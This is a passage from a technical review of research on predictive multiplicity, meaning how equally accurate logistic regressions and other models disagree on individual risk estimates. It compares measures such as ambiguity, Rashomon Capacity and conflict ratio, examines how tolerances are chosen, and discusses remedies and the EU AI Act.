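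The paper's main results use ε = 1%. At that tolerance, for about one in three mammography patients and nearly all sleep apnea patients, at least one competing model changes the estimate by 20 points or more. Any single competing model changes few people's estimates by that much. Discrepancy can be at most 12.5% at these settings, and the three discrepancy values are between a tenth and just under half of that maximum.

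The ambiguity figures depend heavily on both the tolerance and the threshold for how far a prediction must move to count as ambiguous. For rearrest, 16.3% of people are ambiguous at a tolerance of 0.5%, and all of them are at 2%. With the tolerance at 1%, rearrest ambiguity is 100% at a threshold of 10 points, 13.7% at 30 and 5.3% at 40.

The number of features probably explains much of the difference between datasets. Near the baseline, the loss rises roughly as a quadratic function of the weights. If we treat it as exactly quadratic, the furthest that a competing model can move person $i$'s estimate is

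$$\max_{g} \Delta_i(g) \approx \sqrt{2\,\epsilon\,p_i(1-p_i)\,h_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the person's baseline risk. The factor $h_i$ is the sample size times the person's leverage, a standard measure of how unusual someone's features are and how strongly they pull on the fit. Leverages add up to the number of weights in the model, so the average $h_i$ equals the number of weights.

At a tolerance of 1%, the formula gives a move of 20 points for a person with a baseline risk of 50% and an $h_i$ of 8. A typical person near 50% is therefore ambiguous in any model with more than about eight weights. Counting the intercept, the mammography model has 13 weights, the rearrest model 19 and the sleep apnea model 37 (fewer if some features are redundant). Their ambiguity at ε = 1% rises in the same order. The bank marketing model has 58 weights and an ambiguity of 97%. The census income model has as many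 weights as the sleep apnea model but an ambiguity of only 72%. It separates the classes much better, so more of its estimates should be near 0 or 100%, where $p_i(1-p_i)$ is small.

The number of weights also helps explain why sleep apnea has both the highest ambiguity and the lowest discrepancy of the three datasets in the heat maps. With 37 weights to adjust, there is nearly always some change that greatly alters one patient's predicted risk but barely affects most of the others.

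### When AUC defines a competing model

Watson-Daniels and colleagues also defined competing models by AUC, with a tolerance of 0.5 percentage points. Switching from log loss to AUC raised ambiguity from 35% to 45% for mammography and lowered it from 95% to 79% for sleep apnea. In the dissertation, ambiguity for bank marketing fell even more, from 97% to 31%.

The researchers conclude that developers should measure multiplicity with the score they care about. This is sensible advice, but the comparison changes both the score and the size of the tolerance, because half a point of AUC and 0.01 of log loss are not equivalent amounts of performance. Under AUC, mammography ambiguity is 19% at a tolerance of 0.2 points and 86% at 1 point, so a suitable tolerance would reproduce the log loss figure exactly. Mammography and sleep apnea shift in opposite directions, which is better evidence that the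 score matters, since no single conversion between the two tolerances could remove both shifts. All the AUC figures are also lower bounds.

### Whose estimates move

The dissertation breaks down ambiguity by type of person for three datasets. These are its figures for log loss with a tolerance of 1% and a threshold of 20 points.

| People | Mammography | Census income | Bank marketing |
|---|---|---|---|
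| Everyone | 35% | 72% | 97% |
| No duplicates in the data | 92% | 82% | 97% |
| More than 20 duplicates | 8% | 50% | no such people |
| Baseline risk below 10% | 6% | 43% | 96% |
| Baseline risk 45–55% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Baseline risk above 90% | 0% | 91% | 100% |
| Positive cases | 39% | 98% | 100% |
| Negative cases | 32% | 63% | 97% |

Any given model assigns the same estimate to people with identical records, so changing one person's estimate changes it for all of them and increases the loss for each. In the mammography data, 92% of patients with a unique record are ambiguous, compared with 8% of those who share a record with more than 20 others.

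The paper makes the stronger claim that, across datasets, fewer than 10% of people with more than 20 duplicates are ambiguous. The dissertation repeats this claim, but its own table shows 50% for the census data at a tolerance of 1%. The claim holds at a tolerance of 0.5%, where the table shows no ambiguous people with that many duplicates in either dataset. At 2% it fails in both, with 63% for mammography and 70% for the census. Sample size may explain part of the difference between the datasets at 1%, since 20 people are about 2% of the mammography sample but only 0.4% of the census sample. Changing the prediction for a record that 20 people share therefore uses much less of the tolerance in the census data.

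In all three datasets, everyone with a baseline risk of 45–55% is ambiguous. The logistic curve is steepest in this range, so the result reflects the model more than the people. Watson-Daniels and colleagues warn against dismissing it for that reason, because how much a 20-point change matters depends on where the decision thresholds are. The same applies to people with low baseline risks. Few mammography patients with a baseline risk below 10% are ambiguous, but for those who are, a competing model at least triples the predicted risk.

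Where positive cases are rare, they are ambiguous more often than negative cases. In the census data, 98% of people who earned over $50,000 are ambiguous, against 63% of the rest. The researchers relate this to the minority effect in their artificial data. A simpler possible explanation is that when positives are rare, most negative cases get low risk estimates, which are hard to change, while positive cases tend to get estimates nearer the middle. The table doesn't compare positive and negative cases with the same baseline risk, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

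### The result on ethnicity

In the rearrest data, 39% of African Americans, 49% of Caucasians and 98% of Hispanics are ambiguous at a tolerance of 1% and a threshold of 20 points. Watson-Daniels and colleagues present this as evidence that multiplicity can disproportionately affect historically marginalized groups.

The gap is large, but it is specific to one tolerance. At a tolerance of 2%, everyone in the dataset is ambiguous, so the three groups are equal. The researchers also don't say how many Hispanic people the dataset contains or why nearly all of them are affected. The classifiers that Marx and colleagues printed for the same records use age, sex, prior offenses, juvenile record and the type of charge, but not ethnicity. If the logistic regressions also leave it out, people with the same features get the same estimate whatever their ethnicity, and the whole gap must come from differences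 in age, sex and criminal history.

Marx and colleagues had found a different pattern for violent rearrest. In the first version of their paper, 72.9% of African Americans had a yes-or-no prediction that some competing model would reverse, compared with 37.2% of Caucasians and 32.5% of Hispanics. Hispanics made up 579 of the 8,768 people. The two results don't contradict each other, because they concern different outcomes and different kinds of prediction. Together they give good reason to check multiplicity by group, but they don't reliably show which group it affects most.

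### Is a tolerance of 1% reasonable?

Watson-Daniels and colleagues write that the tolerance should reflect uncertainty about the baseline's performance, but they apply the same four log-loss tolerances to every dataset. That uncertainty depends on the amount of data, whereas sample size enters the formula for the largest move only by scaling leverage. With ten times as many people of the same kind, ambiguity at ε = 1% would therefore stay about the same, although the weights would be estimated much more precisely.

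Standard statistical theory offers a rough test, which is not in the paper. If the logistic model is right and the sample is large, the weights that the data can't reject at the 90% level are those whose log loss exceeds the baseline's by at most

$$\epsilon_{90} = \frac{\chi^2_{k,\,0.9}}{2n}$$

where $n$ is the number of people, $k$ is the number of weights, and $\chi^2_{k,\,0.9}$ is the 90th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom. For mammography, $k$ is 13 and the percentile is 19.8, so the tolerance is 19.8/1,922, or about 1.0%.

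A second check is how much of the baseline model's predictive value a competing model may lose within the tolerance. A model that predicted the overall rate of 46% for everyone in the rearrest data would have a log loss of 0.689, compared with 0.612 for the baseline. The features therefore improve the loss by only 0.077, and a competing model at ε = 1% may lose 13% of that improvement. Both checks are calculations from the paper's reported sizes, class ratios and losses.

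| Dataset | Tolerance for a 90% region | Share of the improvement lost at ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Mammography | 1.0% | 5% |
| Sleep apnea | 1.6% | 9% |
| Rearrest | 0.25% | 13% |
| Violent rearrest | 0.16% | about 40% |
| Credit | 0.33% | 13% |
| Bank marketing | 0.72% | 14% |
| Census income | 0.48% | 5% |

By the first check, a 1% tolerance is about right for mammography, slightly strict for sleep apnea and four times too loose for rearrest. With a tolerance of 0.25% for rearrest, the researchers' search could have found ambiguity of at most 16.3%, the figure it found at 0.5%, instead of the reported 51.4%. Mammography would keep its 35% and so have more ambiguity than rearrest, reversing the paper's order. The sleep apnea result would be slightly higher than reported.

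The largest tolerance, 5%, is hard to defend for some of the datasets. In the violent rearrest data, the features improve the log loss by only about 0.025, so a model that gives everyone the same 12% risk would count as competing at this tolerance.

The 90% region is itself lenient for one person's risk, because it covers all the weights at once. A conventional 90% confidence interval for a single person's risk would use one degree of freedom, which gives a tolerance of 0.14% for mammography and 0.025% for rearrest. A range's width grows roughly with the square root of the tolerance, so viable ranges at ε = 1% are nearly three times as wide as these intervals for mammography and about six times as wide for rearrest.

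The bootstrap that Watson-Daniels and colleagues suggest could give a larger tolerance, because it measures how much the baseline's loss varies between samples. But much of that variation is irrelevant when comparing two models, since a sample with many hard cases makes both look worse. A better reason for a larger tolerance is that the theory assumes the logistic model is correct, which is rarely true for real data. Some developers would also accept slightly worse performance for a simpler or fairer model, and their tolerance would depend on how much worse.

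### Training data and linear models

All the performance figures come from the training data. A model that is 0.01 worse there could be better or much worse on new people, especially for sleep apnea, where the model has 37 weights and the data cover only 1,537 patients. Marx and colleagues checked their yes-or-no measures on separate test data. The competing model that changed the most rearrest predictions disagreed with the baseline on 16.8% of training cases and 15.1% of test cases, and its error rate was about one percentage point higher than the baseline's on both. That is reassuring for rearrest labels, but the 2023 paper has no such check for risk estimates.

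The results also cover only logistic regressions. A larger family that includes them, such as one with curves and interactions between features, could contain more competing models and produce more ambiguity. It could also contain a much better baseline, in which case many of the logistic regressions that now count as competing would fall outside the tolerance and some of the disagreement would disappear.

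## How later researchers used, changed and disputed the measures

### A rival measure from the same week

In *Rashomon Capacity*, Hsu and Calmon (2022) proposed another measure of how much competing models' probabilities vary, in the same week of June 2022 that Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun posted their preprint. Watson-Daniels writes in the dissertation that the two papers had different aims, as the preprint extended the existing measures to probabilities while Hsu and Calmon added a new one.

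Rashomon Capacity gives each person a score. To compute it, we assign weights to the competing models and find the central prediction $q$ with the smallest weighted average divergence from theirs. We then choose the weights that make this smallest average as large as possible, and raise 2 to the result:

$$\text{capacity}(x_i) = 2^{C}, \qquad C = \max_{\text{weights}}\ \min_{q}\ \sum_{g} \text{weight}(g)\; D\big(g(x_i)\,\|\,q\big)$$

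Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence with logarithms to base 2, and the exponent $C$ is called the channel capacity in information theory. Suppose someone picks a competing model and draws an outcome at random using that model's risk estimate. $C$ is the most information, in bits, that the outcome can give on average about which model they picked. If all the models agree, the outcome gives no information, so $C$ is 0 and $2^C$ is 1.

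Hsu and Calmon require such a measure to lie between 1 and the number of possible outcomes. It must equal 1 only if all competing models give the person the same prediction, and reach its maximum only if, for every outcome, some competing model gives that outcome a probability of 100%. Adding models must never lower the measure.

For a yes-or-no event, one plus the width of the viable prediction range also meets these four requirements, so they don't favor capacity over the range. The two measures are closely related because, with two possible outcomes, the models at the ends of the range determine the capacity. They differ in scale, as these values calculated from the formula show.

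| Lowest and highest risk | Width of range | Rashomon Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | 20 points | 1.02 |
| 1% and 21% | 20 points | 1.07 |
| 9.3% and 40% | 31 points | 1.07 |
| 10% and 50% | 40 points | 1.11 |
| 10% and 90% | 80 points | 1.44 |

Capacity is higher for a 20-point range near zero than for one in the middle. This is useful for decisions like prescribing blood thinners, which depend on small differences between low risks. But capacity values are hard to interpret, and the guidance in the appendix doesn't help. It gives a capacity of 1.3 for 10% and 50%, and more than 1.8 for any gap above 70 points, and neither figure matches the formula. The advice that a value above 1.1 may already be significant fits the formula better.

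Hsu and Calmon also extended the search to neural networks, where the exact methods for logistic regression don't work. They start from a trained network and adjust its weights step by step to raise one person's score for one outcome, stopping when the loss reaches the limit. This found more variation than training networks from different random starting points, but it still gives only a lower bound on the variation.

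In a case study on the ProPublica data, they trained 1,000 networks and kept those with a loss below 0.685, the lowest being 0.68. One 49-year-old with two prior convictions received scores from 0.27 to 0.89. Such wide disagreement is unsurprising because the networks had learned so little. A model that gives everyone a risk of 50% has a log loss of 0.693, so even the best network barely improved on that, and the cutoff allowed networks whose improvement was over a third smaller.

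### Limited places and the choice of what to predict

In *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023) count the people whom some competing model would move into or out of a fixed number of places, and call them "flippable". They focus on places because a higher risk estimate doesn't always change what happens to someone. If a hospital gives 50 places in a care program to the patients with the highest scores, raising every score by the same amount leaves the same 50 patients in the program.

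Suppose two of the five people in the earlier worked example can be selected. The baseline and models A and C select persons 4 and 5. Model B estimates a risk of 75% for person 3 and 68% for person 4, so it selects person 3 instead of person 4. Persons 3 and 4 are therefore flippable, although no model changes person 4's estimate by more than 2 points. Persons 1 and 2 are not flippable, although their estimates can change by 25 points. So the original ambiguity measure can miss people whose outcome depends on the model and include people whose outcome doesn't.

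Watson-Daniels and colleagues build the loss limit into their search for candidate models, which the original search did not do. This is easier for them because their models are linear regressions with squared error. After a suitable rescaling of the features, a model's extra loss equals the squared distance between its weights and the baseline's. The level set is then a ball of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ around the baseline, and no competing model can move a person's predicted value by more than $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ times the length of their rescaled feature vector. According to Watson-Daniels, quick calculations can prove that many people are not flippable and find a model that flips some of the others. Only the remaining cases need a slow integer program.

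The paper is mainly about the choice of what to predict, which developers make before they train any model. Its data come from Obermeyer and colleagues' well-known study of a program for high-risk patients. The healthcare system had ranked patients by predicted cost, which favored White patients because Black patients with the same needs incur lower costs. Watson-Daniels and colleagues found that the choice of target could affect selections considerably more than the choice among near-optimal models for one target, so an ambiguity figure for a single target can leave out the larger source of arbitrariness. The racial makeup of the high-risk group varied by more than 10 percent between targets. A combined score predicted each of three targets reasonably well and also selected a high share of Black patients.

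### Which predictions change after an update

Developers often replace a deployed model after collecting more data. The share of predictions that change is called predictive churn. If one model is right 90% of the time and its replacement 91%, churn can range from 1% to 19%, depending on how much their errors overlap. In *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024) tested whether ambiguity before an update could identify the predictions that would change.

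Researchers later trained neural networks on three datasets about income, credit and mortgages. They counted a prediction as ambiguous if networks trained with different random seeds gave different yes-or-no labels. To test a large model update, they compared a network trained on half the data with one trained on all of it. For a small update, they trained the first network on 95% of the data. They repeated the tests with "uncertainty-aware" networks, which take into account how far a new case is from the training data.

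| Network and data | Ambiguous predictions | Changed by large update | Share of those changes already ambiguous | Same share for small update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, income | 4.7% | 5.8% | 58% | 73% |
| Standard, credit | 5.3% | 5.0% | 47% | 85% |
| Standard, mortgages | 2.1% | 4.2% | 68% | 78% |
| Uncertainty-aware, income | 12% | 7.4% | 64% | 91% |
| Uncertainty-aware, credit | 10% | 6.7% | 67% | 81% |
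| Uncertainty-aware, mortgages | 14% | 12% | 44% | 81% |

According to the dissertation's abstract, more than 50% of the predictions that changed were ambiguous. That is true of all the small updates but only four of the six large ones. The connection is strong even where the share was lower. With standard networks on the credit data, about 5% of predictions were ambiguous, but they made up 47% of the changes.

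A lower share of the ambiguous predictions changed in that case. It was less than half, since the changed predictions that were already ambiguous make up 2.4% of all predictions (47% of 5.0%). For standard networks on the mortgage data, the same calculation gives 2.9% (68% of 4.2%), but only 2.1% of predictions were ambiguous at all, so those figures can't describe the same set of models.

A prediction's closeness to the 50% cut-off might be a simpler warning sign that works as well, since predictions near the cut-off are easy to reverse by any means. Watson-Daniels and colleagues found that this closeness tracked both kinds of instability well for the uncertainty-aware networks, but its usefulness varied for the standard ones. The uncertainty-aware networks also had more ambiguity than the standard ones on every dataset.

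### One dissenting model or half of them

Ambiguity counts a person as soon as one competing model conflicts with the baseline, however many others agree with the baseline. Hsu and Calmon give an extreme example with 1,000 cases and a tolerance of one error. If the family of models is flexible enough to include, for every case, a model that gets only that case wrong, ambiguity can be 100%. Rashomon Capacity has the same problem, because its fourth requirement is that it can't fall when models that agree are added to the set.

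In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) cite the work on risk estimates only briefly and return to yes-or-no labels. Their "conflict ratio" is the share of competing models that give a person the less common label, so it runs from 0 to 0.5. They describe it as similar to self-consistency, Cooper and colleagues' earlier measure of how much models' predictions about one person agree.

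They also define a "δ-ambiguity", which is easy to confuse with the ambiguity in this report. Their δ is a share of models, while the δ of Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun is a distance between risk estimates. In the worked example, one of the four models gives person 2 a different label from the other three, and one does the same for person 3. Both people have a conflict ratio of 0.25, so δ-ambiguity at 0.2 is 40%. Ambiguity at a deviation threshold of 20 points is 60%, because it also includes person 1, who gets the same label from all four models.

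Frohnapfel and colleagues also object to holding the training data fixed. They built an artificial dataset in which half the points lie in a region with randomly mixed labels. Ten thousand decision trees trained on the same 8,000 points largely agreed even in that region, but 200 trees, each trained on a different random sample of 800 of those points, revealed most of the conflict. Resampling also exposed more disagreement in American employment data. Both experiments, however, used a very loose tolerance of 10 percentage points of accuracy. In the employment data, the best tree was right 77.6% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common answer, so a competing tree could lose about 40% of the best tree's improvement over that guess.

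For logistic regression, choosing a suitable tolerance partly answers this objection. If the tolerance is set for a 90% region, the level set should include about 90% of models refit on resampled data of the same size. It then covers most ordinary sampling variation, but not errors in recording the features or a change in the population.

Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend retraining a few hundred models with different settings and resampled data when a model family is too complex to search exactly. They checked this on simple decision trees, for which an algorithm called TreeFARMS can list every competing model. On the COMPAS data, about 500 retrained trees gave an ordinary ambiguity of 0.48, compared with 0.52 for the full list of over two million. Marx and colleagues' 1,100 logistic regressions, by contrast, missed most of the ambiguity. Resampling probably explains part of the difference,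 but the studies also used different models and tolerances. The result is encouraging, but 500 models may not be enough for neural networks.

The argument for worst-case measures is that a conflict ratio depends on how someone samples the models. In the region with mixed labels, if a training method produced only models that always predicted "yes", those models would be as accurate as any others and would never conflict. The comparison with TreeFARMS had the same problem, because the full list gives every tree equal weight while retraining favors the trees that ordinary training produces. For thresholds above zero, the estimates of δ-ambiguity from the retrained trees were too high on two datasets and tended to be too low on the third.

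A viable prediction range needs no such weighting, and an exact search for it rules out any competing model with a more extreme estimate. A conflict ratio of zero among 500 models offers no such guarantee, as Frohnapfel and colleagues acknowledge. Rare models can matter, too. Hsu and Calmon warn that a malicious developer could select a model to manipulate someone's score without visibly changing performance, and a conflict ratio would give that one model almost no weight. The conflict ratio is better for measuring how ordinary retraining would affect a person's prediction, while the range is better for finding what a developer could have done.

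### The argument from the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document accuracy for "specific persons" as well as overall. Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that a system can't make a reliable prediction about someone when equally accurate models give conflicting predictions for that person. They propose that providers give the organizations using a system a tool that computes the conflict ratio for anyone the system assesses.

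The same provisions also mention groups of persons, so a provider could argue that reporting accuracy by group is enough. After the paper was written, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review (July 2026).

### What to do when models disagree

One option is to give no estimate to anyone whose prediction depends on the choice of model. At the main settings of the original experiments, nearly all sleep apnea patients would get no estimate, so abstaining is practical for this group only with a stricter tolerance or a higher deviation threshold.

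Another option is to pass these cases to a human reviewer, as Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend for people with high conflict ratios, though they don't test whether reviewers do better. A reviewer who sees only the same uninformative record may be just as arbitrary, so this option is most promising when the reviewer can gather more information. Hsu and Calmon suggest showing decision-makers a small set of conflicting models. On the COMPAS data, 10 well-chosen networks out of 163 showed most of the variation in scores.

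Developers can also average the competing models' risk estimates. Because log loss is convex, the averaged estimates have a loss no higher than the average of the models' losses, so they stay within the tolerance. Hsu and Calmon found that averaging could reduce Rashomon Capacity, though they consider it impractical for very large models. Penalties on large weights could also reduce capacity in logistic regression. Calibration slightly lowered capacity for decision trees but slightly raised it for random forests on two datasets.

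Averaging models can hide their disagreement without reducing it. In the worked example, the average of the four models gives persons 1, 2 and 3 risks of 16.5%, 36% and 56.25%. If this average is deployed, none of the four models is 20 points away from the deployed estimate, so ambiguity falls from 60% to zero. The average is a less arbitrary choice than any one model, but person 1's estimates still range from 9% to 35%, and a doctor who sees only 16.5% wouldn't know that.

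The remaining option is to reconcile the models by using data to correct the predictions on which they conflict. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin aim to resolve such conflicts in their 2026 paper. Suppose two models predict average risks of 30% and 50% for the same 200 people. The observed rate in a new group of that size has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so it will usually show that at least one model is wrong and by how much.

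This works only if the same two models disagree about many similar people. In the sleep apnea data, the competing model that the researchers found to conflict most with the baseline changed the estimates for about 18 patients (1.2%) by 20 points or more. The standard error for a group of 18 is about 12 points, so settling a 20-point disagreement would need far more data.
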